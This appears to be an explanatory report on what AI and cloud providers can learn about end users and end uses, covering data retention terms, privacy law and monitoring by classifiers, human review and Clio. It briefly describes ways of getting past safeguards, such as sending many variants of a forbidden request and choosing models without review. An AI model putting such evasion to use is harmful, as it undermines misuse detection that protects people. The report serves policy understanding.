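# How AI and cloud providers learn who uses their technology, and for what

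## Customers, end users and end uses: what there is to know

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out processors, storage and networks in their own data centres. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train AI models and sell access to them, directly or through a cloud provider. Both keep records on the organisations that pay them, but those records often do not show who ultimately uses the technology, or for what. For example, a bank that buys access to a language model to answer letters and a software firm that buys access to the same model to build a product for police forces can place almost identical orders. A provider's visibility is what it can find out about its end users and their purposes.

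### Four separate facts

The customer is the person or organisation that holds the account or signs the contract. If the customer is a company, the provider may also want to know its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Someone the provider would have turned away can own a trading firm in another country, for example. The end user is the person or organisation that actually uses the service, and the end use is the purpose they use it for. When a hospital buys a transcription tool, the hospital is the customer, its doctors are the end users, and writing up consultations is the end use.

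A provider can be certain who its customer is without knowing who the end users are or what they use the technology for. A defence ministry can prove its identity, but that doesn't show whether it will use a service for payroll or for air strikes. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposes identity checks on buyers of large amounts of computing, also separates identity from use. Companies already give their banks proof of identity and ownership, so a cloud provider could obtain it too, but a customer's statement about its planned use is much harder to verify.

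Providers do collect statements from customers about who will use their technology and for what. Anthropic requires one from first-time customers on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out AI models from many makers. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the form has fields for the company's name, website, industry and use cases, and for whether the users will be inside the company, outside it, or both. AWS opens access as soon as the customer submits the form, before anyone can check the answers. One submission from an organisation's top account also covers its other accounts, and customers who reach Claude through one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) skip the form. The answers are still useful because the provider can compare them with later use, but they are only claims, and a customer with something to hide can give false ones.

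### Three kinds of record

Account and billing data include the customer's name, address, payment card, tax number and sometimes identity documents, along with the IP addresses from which people log in. These records show who pays, but they show who owns the customer only if the provider has asked, and they rarely reveal the end user or the end use. They are also the easiest records to falsify. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud providers could do for AI regulators, found that customers can fake much of this information.

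Usage metadata show how much a customer uses, when, where, and which services, but not the content of that use. They include the items on a bill but not the customer's name, which is account data. The provider meters consumption itself, so the customer has little chance to tamper with the figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates the type of hardware ordered and the hours of use as very hard or impossible to alter. It also explains what a provider can infer from usage metadata. If tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network run at a steady rate with little outside traffic, somebody is probably training a large model. A customer can disguise the pattern, but doing so will probably slow the computing.

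Providers get more detailed metadata when a customer buys answers from a model rather than raw computing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that all four count the tokens (word fragments) a model reads and writes in each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. A region entry shows where a request entered the system and how it was routed, but not necessarily where the computer was, and an authenticated account falls short of a verified legal identity. Token counts also reveal little about purpose, since translating a restaurant menu leaves nearly the same trace as translating a wiretap of the same length. But metadata occasionally reveal more than the customer intended. AWS's *Data protection* warns that text typed into labels and name fields may end up in billing or diagnostic logs, so a project named after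 its target could disclose its end use.

Customer content is what the customer stores, sends or receives, including files, prompts and model outputs. It is the best evidence of end use and the hardest to obtain. Cloud providers that rent out infrastructure typically design their systems so that they cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data. Some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents even the provider from reading the data. A model service has to process a prompt to answer it, so the text must pass through someone's machines. The remaining questions are whose machines those are, how long they keep the text, and whether a person may read it. Even a provider that reads everything can still have to guess at the end use. For example, the transcript of a phone call shows what two people said to each other, but it may not show how the customer obtained it or what will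 happen to the speakers.

### From the AI company to the end user

In the longest common arrangement, an AI company supplies a model to a cloud provider, which runs it. An integrator builds the cloud provider's service into its own product and sells that product to a customer, whose staff or clients are the end users. The chain is often shorter, and one firm can have several of these roles. Google, for example, makes models, runs a cloud and sells finished applications.

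Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge thins out in both directions along such a chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The users know their own purposes best and may never hear of the weaknesses. They add one more party, the recipient, who feels the effect of the system without having had any part in running it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar imbalance in the roles that the European Union's AI Act lays down, with more technical expertise at the model's maker and a better view of actual uses further down. (The vocabulary is treacherous here. A "deployer" under the Act is the organisation that uses the system; for Reed and colleagues it is the firm in the middle that adapts the model.)

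Each party generally sees only the components it manages itself, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) places integrators, the firms with user-facing products, at the boundary between AI systems and the public. These firms will often know end users who are unknown to the companies upstream. Reed and colleagues note that integrators are also often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

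These accounts describe how the chain is built, but none of them measures what particular firms know. Product documentation is more concrete, and it shows that the company billing a customer isn't always the one that can see how the customer uses the model. For example, a customer can buy the same Claude model through AWS in two ways. Under Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS handles billing and identity data. The customer also gives Anthropic its name, type of entity, country and intended use at sign-up. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model and processes the content, and Anthropic sees almost nothing.

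### One message, four routes

Suppose an analyst at a government agency asks a model to translate the text of an intercepted message. The case is invented, but each route to the model exists.

(a) The analyst uses a consumer app on a private account, so the analyst is both the customer and the end user. The AI company has an email address, perhaps a payment card, and the message, none of which has to mention the agency. Unless the text shows where it came from, the company cannot tell an intercepted message from a note by the analyst's cousin.

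(b) The agency has its own account with the AI company. The company now knows the agency's name and declared purpose, but it can't identify the analyst unless each employee has a separate login. The message is identical to the one before but much more informative, because a private conversation sent by an intelligence service suggests an end use that the same conversation sent by a stranger does not. Identity and content are each weak evidence of purpose alone but can be strong evidence together, which is one reason it matters so much when different firms hold them.

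(c) The agency subscribes to a document-analysis product that an integrator has built on Claude and runs in its own Bedrock account. AWS knows the integrator as its customer. The message passes through AWS's machines. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers may sort it by type of harm, and AWS may ask the integrator to explain suspicious use. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's personnel have no access to the machines that run the model. AWS may pass model makers anonymised statistics from its classifiers, but not the text of the message.

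For some models, a person may read the message. AWS's *Data retention* lists three, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told customers that they must first agree to let it share their data with Anthropic. By November, AWS had stopped asking new customers for that permission and stated that it does not share the data. Changes to terms of service can therefore change which company sees customers' content within months, even if the technology stays the same.

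Other cloud providers have different arrangements. Ansari reports that Google runs its own classifier for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's models on Google's platform, in addition to Anthropic's filters.

(d) The agency runs the model on a government network with no outside connection, so the prompt never leaves that network. The AI company knows which model it delivered and under which contract, and a cloud provider that supplied the equipment knows roughly how much the agency could compute. Microsoft described a similar limit in its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), writing that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and has no view of the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other providers support. The engineering supports Microsoft on this point, though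 a company under criticism has reason to stress how little it can know. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of a model and found none adequate against a state that runs its own infrastructure, since nearly all of them rely on a cooperative platform.

| Route | What the AI company can learn | What the cloud provider can learn | What the integrator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
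| (a) Consumer app | The analyst's account details, usage and message, but not the agency | How much computing the AI company rents, if it rents any | No integrator |
| (b) Agency's direct account | The agency's name, declared purpose and usage; the message, as far as the contract allows | As in (a), plus the agency's billing and identity data if it bought through the cloud provider | No integrator |
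| (c) Integrator's product on Bedrock | Anonymised misuse statistics; possibly the integrator's declared purpose | The integrator's account and usage; the message in automated checks, and in staff review for some models | The agency's name, the analyst's login and usually the message |
| (d) Disconnected government network | The contract and the model delivered | The equipment or capacity supplied, if any | The product delivered, and whatever the agency chooses to tell it |

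The records alone do not establish the end use on any route. At best they support an inference, and the party best placed to make it differs from row to row. The person who wrote the message, the "recipient" in Reed and colleagues' sense, does not appear in anyone's account data.

### Why ignorance and knowledge can both do harm

Confidentiality, state secrecy and know-your-customer duties affect how much of the table holds in practice. Providers promise their customers confidentiality, and some agree to zero data retention, which means they do not keep prompts and outputs after answering. States keep their military and intelligence uses secret, often by confining them to networks that only people with a security clearance may enter. By contrast, know-your-customer duties push providers to find out who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it intends to do.

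A provider cannot enforce its own rules until it learns that a customer may be breaking them. In 2025 Microsoft first reported that interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August that year *The Guardian* published allegations that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review and noted that its standard terms forbid such use, a prohibition that had been in the contract all along. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that investigators also need records to trace an incident back to the people responsible.

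When a provider doesn't know who is using its technology, people who broke no rules can be harmed too. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* warns firms that build products on its models that if OpenAI cannot tell their end users apart, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

A provider that knows too much can also put people at risk. A journalist translating a leaked intercept would send the same prompt as the analyst, but a provider that keeps and reads it then holds evidence that could expose a source. Providers hand over records when governments make enforceable demands, and attackers sometimes break into cloud companies. Ansari observes that a regime for monitoring individual queries is legally closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Businesses face a risk too, because an inspection that reveals the end use may also reveal trade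 secrets.

Some designs let a provider tell end users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends that integrators attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each end user and that the integrator can make by scrambling a username or email address. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same method at an intermediary that forwards requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The model's maker can then see that forty suspicious requests came from one person, and can block only that person. OpenAI's identifiers are optional, and they work only if the integrator assigns them honestly.

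## Confidentiality by contract and the keeping of prompts and outputs

When an agency buys a model directly from an AI company, its prompts pass through the company's machines, and the contract largely determines what the company may do with them. Contractual confidentiality is a provider's promise to limit who sees a customer's content and for what purposes. The promise has exceptions, such as court orders. A customer that can prove a breach can sue.

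### Not training, not keeping, not looking

A provider can promise not to train its models on customer content, not to keep the content after answering, or not to let its staff look at it. People often treat these three promises as one. If a law firm asks a model to check a draft merger agreement, a provider that has promised only not to train on the draft can still store it for a month, show it to an employee if an automated filter flags it, and hand it over to a court.

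OpenAI's terms for its application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests, have separate rules for training on customers' data, storing it and letting staff read it. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, but it normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Under another arrangement, Private Retention, it encrypts the stored content and does not let staff read it unless the law requires it.

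Deleting prompts and outputs protects the customer most, because nobody can later read, leak, subpoena or train on them. It also destroys the evidence that an abuse investigation would need.

Providers still store some customer data under zero data retention. OpenAI treats "application state", the data that some features need in order to work, separately from its abuse logs, so uploaded files and saved conversations can stay on its servers until the customer deletes them. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review whatever the customer's settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer that lets a model consult Google Maps cannot switch off the 30-day storage of its prompts. Even on projects with zero retention for OpenAI's models, Google still records usage metadata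 (token counts and response times).

### What each provider keeps, and who may read it

OpenAI keeps abuse logs for 30 days by default, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. It keeps no abuse log for audio transcription, the service a customer would use to turn recorded phone calls into text. If the customer then asks a chat model to summarise the transcript, the text enters the 30-day log.

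OpenAI's customers can apply for two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse logs but leaves every feature of the platform available, including those that store data. Zero Data Retention also keeps content out of the logs, and it stops the main text services from saving responses. OpenAI must approve both, and approved customers become responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. OpenAI can also withdraw an exemption for particular models and customers, with written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, called Safety Retention, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

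On 9 June 2026, Anthropic tightened its rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. So far these are the Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Other Claude models stay under customers' existing terms. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Flagged material can be kept longer, in some cases for up to two years according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

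Google's retention periods differ by model. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log prompts that look suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days. For models it designates as "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's newer flagship models, it logs every prompt and response but keeps them for only 30 days. The 90-day rule applies to customers who accepted Google's standard online terms. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt by default, regardless of how risky their use is.

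Microsoft's rules for OpenAI models on Azure are harder to determine. If its systems flag a possible violation, Microsoft may take a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for human review. A Microsoft moderator told a customer that the storage period was up to 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to have the monitoring modified, though Microsoft has warned that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

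AWS lets Bedrock customers limit how much of their prompts and outputs it keeps by choosing a retention mode, and it refuses requests to any model that needs more retention than the mode allows. An organisation can also bar all its staff from choosing anything but zero retention. For many models, including Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no prompts or outputs whichever mode the customer picks, but it keeps all of them for Claude Fable. AWS's documents differ on how much of this retained data its staff may read. Its retention page allows review of any request, while its page on abuse detection for its European cloud mentions human review only of flagged traffic.

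| Service | Kept for abuse checks | Who may read it | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Most prompts and outputs, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI's staff | Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's API, Covered Models | All prompts and outputs, at least 30 days | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
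| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Automatic under a Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, newer OpenAI models | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, if flagged | For some models, with the model maker's approval |
| Azure, OpenAI models | A sample of flagged content, up to 30 days by the 2025 account | Microsoft's reviewers | Modified abuse monitoring, on application |
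| AWS, Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | AWS's staff | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
| AWS, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged content, up to 30 days | Automated checks | On request, for eligible customers |

### When another firm's cloud sells the model

An AI company usually loses access to some or all of customers' prompts and outputs when a cloud provider sells its model, depending on the deal. Microsoft promised Azure customers in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* that their prompts and outputs were not available to OpenAI.

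The three large clouds handle Claude prompts and outputs differently. On Bedrock, Anthropic normally sees neither, but AWS at first required data sharing for Fable. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that content sent to every earlier model had stayed inside AWS.

On Azure, by contrast, Microsoft states that Anthropic operates Claude and is the data processor, even though Claude runs in Microsoft's data centres. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can send flagged content out of Azure to Anthropic's safety team. It also quoted a consultant who wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank had banned Claude on Azure over how it handles data.

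Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of what happens to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data on Google's cloud. Google writes that customers must allow it to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic writes that the retained data stay in Google's cloud. Anthropic's tools may examine the data there, since Google mentions that model makers run automated checks on the logs, or one of the pages may be out of date.

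An AI company can decide whether anyone keeps a customer's prompts and outputs, even if it never sees them itself. When a customer asks Google for zero retention on OpenAI's models, Google forwards the request to OpenAI, which approves or refuses it. A customer's existing approval for OpenAI's own API does not carry over. AWS decides on exemptions from retention together with the model's maker. A customer that switches to a cloud provider to keep its data away from the AI company may therefore still need that company's approval for zero retention.

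### The dispute of September 2026

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called its June retention policy unpopular and a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". But it considered the policy essential because some attacks span many requests. Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within days of the launch while its lawyers studied the terms. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models, along with a new monitoring system.

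Anthropic made a concession on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention.

Two weeks later, on 14 September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* described large companies' growing fear that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) relayed the details, which came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Nvidia, the chip designer, reportedly limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a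 consultancy that works largely for the US government, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model on proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and companies, wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention from Anthropic before offering the models through its own products. None of the five companies immediately answered Reuters.

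It is unclear whether Palantir got its guarantee. Reuters reported only that Palantir had pressed for one, but TMTPost's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型*, a Chinese news item from the same day, reported that Palantir had already persuaded Anthropic to promise irrevocable zero retention for all models.

The retention term at issue was Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable. OpenAI was in the story because of a separate claim that it might have trained on user data to help solve a mathematical problem. Both companies said that they do not train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in, but that they do collect metadata. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, Anthropic added that it aggregates and anonymises this metadata and does not train on it.

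That answer deals with training, but Anthropic's June change concerned the keeping of prompts and outputs. A customer who fully believes the answer can still worry that a month of its security research is stored on another company's servers, where a hacker or a court could reach it. Palantir's demand addressed that worry more directly. Anthropic's *Covered Models* reserves the right to modify or withdraw the temporary zero-retention offer, and OpenAI reserves a similar right over its exemptions. An irrevocable promise would remove those rights.

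It would also reduce what Anthropic can find out about Palantir's customers, since Palantir is an integrator and many of its end users work for governments. Some of the other companies also had commercial interests in the dispute. Nvidia makes its own models, and Microsoft, according to the same report, was using the worries to sell isolated cloud environments and its own AI products.

### What privacy law forbids

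Providers often cite privacy when they decline to read a customer's content, and they may mean their contract, the law or both. The law has no general ban on providers reading customers' content.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. A provider is usually the processor for its customers' content. Article 28 allows a processor to use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs a separate legal basis. An engineer who browses a customer's files out of curiosity therefore breaks the law as well as the contract. Reading the same files to check for abuse can be lawful if the contract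 provides for it, the review is necessary, and the provider limits who has access and for how long.

The GDPR thus gives legal force to limits that the parties largely write themselves. A provider could argue that it has a legitimate interest in stopping serious misuse even if the contract doesn't mention it. That argument would be hard to make after promising never to look at customers' data, because the legal test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The GDPR also protects only the personal data of living people. Nvidia's chip designs contain little such data, so Nvidia has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law to protect them.

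The EU's ePrivacy Directive is stricter. It forbids anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or intercepting communications on public networks and services without the users' consent, with exceptions such as legally authorised surveillance. The directive fits email and messaging much better than it fits a file in cloud storage or a prompt, which is not obviously a message from one person to another.

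US federal law restricts providers from disclosing customers' communications more than from reading them. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, companies that provide communications or remote computing services to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications to outsiders. The exceptions include the customer's consent, protection of the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The act also bans unauthorised access, but not access that the provider authorises. The Wiretap Act covers interception in transit, with exceptions for consent and for protecting the provider's service. Some states go further. California, for instance, generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

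Even for medical records, US law mostly sets conditions on keeping data rather than forbidding it. Customers that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum may send OpenAI patients' information under Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content. The law does push providers towards looking for child sexual abuse material. They must report apparent material that they find, although the federal statute does not require them to search for it.

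Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before anyone sold answers from language models, and Ansari finds that the law on monitoring individual queries lags behind the technology. Providers fill the gap with their own policies. Microsoft protects all customer data as if they included personal data, without opening them to check. None of the laws above requires that much restraint. Microsoft followed this policy in 2025, when it investigated the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure without opening the ministry's files.

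### The case for never looking

If the law leaves the choice mostly to providers, they need a reason to bind themselves. The strictest argument for confidentiality has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers entrust providers with their own secrets and with personal data about other people.
2. A promise of confidentiality that the provider can set aside at its discretion is worth little.
3. So a provider should not look at content even when it suspects misuse.

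The premise about secrets is true. The customers Anthropic consulted mentioned privileged legal material, drug-safety reports and non-public information, and many work under rules about who may see it. Booz Allen and the Dutch bank reportedly gave up useful tools to protect confidentiality, which suggests the need is real even though companies that sell confidentiality have reason to stress it.

However, the premise groups customers with the people in their data, and the interests of the two can conflict. A hospital and its patients both want the provider's staff to stay out of the medical records. When an agency stores recordings of people's phone calls without their knowledge, those people also have a privacy interest in the files, but confidentiality mainly protects the agency from discovery. Some of them might let a reviewer listen if that ended the recording. The premise supports a strong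 duty to the customer, but it supports a duty to the people in the data only when the customer is not wronging them.

Recent events support the worry about providers' discretion. Customers who had built their work around zero retention found in June 2026 that it did not cover Anthropic's best model, and AWS has since changed who receives Fable data. A bank cannot easily tell its regulator where client data will be next year if the provider can change the terms.

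But customers accept many exceptions. They accept that providers obey court orders and keep images of suspected child abuse, and neither was at issue in the September dispute. They seem to care more about whether the provider can widen an exception on its own and whether they would find out. The promise keeps much of its value under a rule with a written trigger, few readers and a log that nobody can edit, but less if the provider can keep data for whatever is "reasonably necessary". Advance notice also helps. When OpenAI tells a customer in writing that it will start keeping flagged content, the customer can move its sensitive work elsewhere, though a dishonest customer can also use the warning to hide evidence.

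A customer can agree to review in advance, and a provider that then reviews the customer's prompts and outputs keeps its promise. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Bedrock comes close to this arrangement, because to use Claude Fable a customer must choose a setting that permits review. The customer knows the condition and can use an older model if it objects.

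This kind of consent has weaknesses. On Google's cloud, one authorised person accepts the terms for a whole project, and this binds everyone who later uses it. The people whose data appear in the prompts have no say. Review by consent also won't catch a careful wrongdoer, who can pick a model that doesn't require it. It works best against stolen passwords, rogue employees and customers who need the newest model badly enough to accept the conditions.

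A provider that has promised not to read a customer's content can still act when it suspects misuse. It can ask the customer for an explanation, as AWS does, and suspend the account if none comes. But a provider that acts without reading will make more mistakes, and some of those mistakes will harm honest customers.

The strongest objection to never examining prompts and outputs, or not keeping them at all, is that some misuse shows only across many messages. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. OpenAI agrees, and its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another. The two companies differ more on who holds the data and who is told the result than on whether to examine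 patterns over time.

Under Anthropic's new system, automated checks send warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This works when a rogue trader at a bank is responsible for the misuse, but it is little use if the bank's management ordered it, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also alerts the customer but tells OpenAI the category and severity of the problem, so that it can take action against the account. OpenAI's staff still cannot read the content, so if the customer insists that an apparent attack was an authorised security test, they have to judge that claim from whatever the customer agrees to show them.

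## Monitoring use without staff reading content

OpenAI's new system uses software to examine content that its staff are not allowed to examine. Other providers do something similar, so they can learn what customers use their technology for while keeping a promise that no employee will look at customers' content. How much a provider learns depends on the method. It can scan requests as they arrive, have people review only the requests the scan flags, summarise large numbers of conversations at once, or ignore content and study how its machines behave.

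### Classifiers that scan each request

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that sorts text or images into categories. Its makers train it on labelled examples, such as real threats and harmless jokes. When a request arrives, the provider's software passes it to the classifier, which scores it for each category of harm. If a score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the request, records it, refers it to staff or warns the customer. The provider can check the model's answer to the request in the same way. Nobody has to keep the text afterwards, so a classifier can work even under zero data retention.

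Providers offer this kind of filtering in different forms. According to Ansari, Anthropic runs its checks on its own servers and can respond by slowing, suspending or closing an account. Google lets customers set how strictly it blocks hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. AWS sells a configurable filter, and OpenAI offers a free one that a customer's software can call before or after calling the main model. The AWS and OpenAI tools mainly help honest customers police their own end users. A customer that intends misuse can leave them out, leaving only the provider's own abuse detection.

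None of Google's four categories covers a phone call that somebody recorded without permission.

Classifiers also make mistakes in the categories they are built to detect. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, compared Anthropic's classifiers with Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation looked. The two agreed fairly well across groups of similar conversations, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because these are full of personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. Newer classifiers may do better, but they may still struggle to tell a résumé from a secret file on a job applicant, because the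 two can contain the same facts.

### Human review of flagged cases

A person who reads the conversation can correct some of these mistakes. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would keep and inspect a log only when a high-precision signal indicated a particular kind of misuse, such as developing a pathogen. High precision means most flags are correct, which is hard to achieve when misuse is rare.

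In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million conversations in a month, and 100 of them are misuse. Its classifier flags 99% of misuse and 0.1% of innocent conversations. It therefore flags 99 cases of misuse and about 10,000 innocent conversations. Reviewers receive about 10,100 conversations, of which just under 1% are misuse.

The classifier in this example is very accurate. Most of its flags are wrong only because innocent conversations outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to one. If the provider could cut false alarms without missing more misuse, the numbers would change as follows:

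| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |

Reviewing only flagged conversations still limits confidentiality for large customers. Staff would read only about 1 in 1,000 innocent conversations, but a bank that sends a million innocent requests a month should expect them to read about 1,000 of its own. At five minutes per conversation, the reviewers in the example would need about 840 hours, the work of more than five full-time employees for a month. After a hundred false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer may dismiss the one real case. Skipping review and automatically suspending every flagged account would be worse, because most of the suspended customers would be innocent.

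Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more misuse. A second check with the same error rates would leave 98 true flags and only about 10 false ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, so it helps to add a different kind of evidence. Goemans and colleagues suggest inspecting logs when a content flag coincides with a jump in computing use, unless the use fits a verified customer's legitimate purposes.

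Counting flags by account can also help. If all 100 cases of misuse came from one account, that account would get 99 flags, while an account with 100 harmless conversations would usually get none. Counting would not help if the cases came from 100 different accounts.

The example also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they read it, which they might not do with the analyst's intercepted message.

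### Clio and the analysis of many conversations

Classifiers look for harms that their makers anticipated. Anthropic built Clio to discover uses that nobody had thought to look for, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, Clio works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
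2. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups them into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. Clio sorts the rest into broader categories for analysts to browse.

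An analyst might learn that many people ask Claude to fix web applications, but would not see any of their conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about troubling topics, such as making illegal drugs, it sorted 84% correctly. To test privacy, they ran an automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. It was correct on 98% of a separate set of test examples.

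These results are good evidence of what people talk about but weaker evidence of end use. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish a user's intent, show what happens after a conversation or detect an isolated case of extreme misuse. The privacy thresholds also remove much of what an investigator would want to know. If a ministry used one account to translate thousands of intercepted calls, Clio would discard the cluster because it came from a single account.

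For safety work, Anthropic therefore runs a different version of Clio. This version has no minimum cluster sizes or final privacy check, and its results can be linked to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of authorised staff can see these results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules.

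This version has led to enforcement. It exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. It also exposed accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission, which meant Anthropic had been serving end users it knew nothing about. Anthropic does not suspend accounts based on clusters alone.

Clio has one version that protects customers' anonymity and another, used for safety, that can identify who is doing what. Neither covers everyone. The safety version examines consumer conversations and some of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Some of the most sensitive end uses are likely to be on the excluded accounts.

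In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, design studies with the research version. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations, none from business or API customers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Descriptions can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where there is none. A cluster that seems to show misuse is therefore reason to investigate, but weak evidence against any particular customer.

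Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the results. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and found that it can still leak private information despite its layered protections. They argue that the audit did not rule this out.

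### Recognising the work from power, network and chip use

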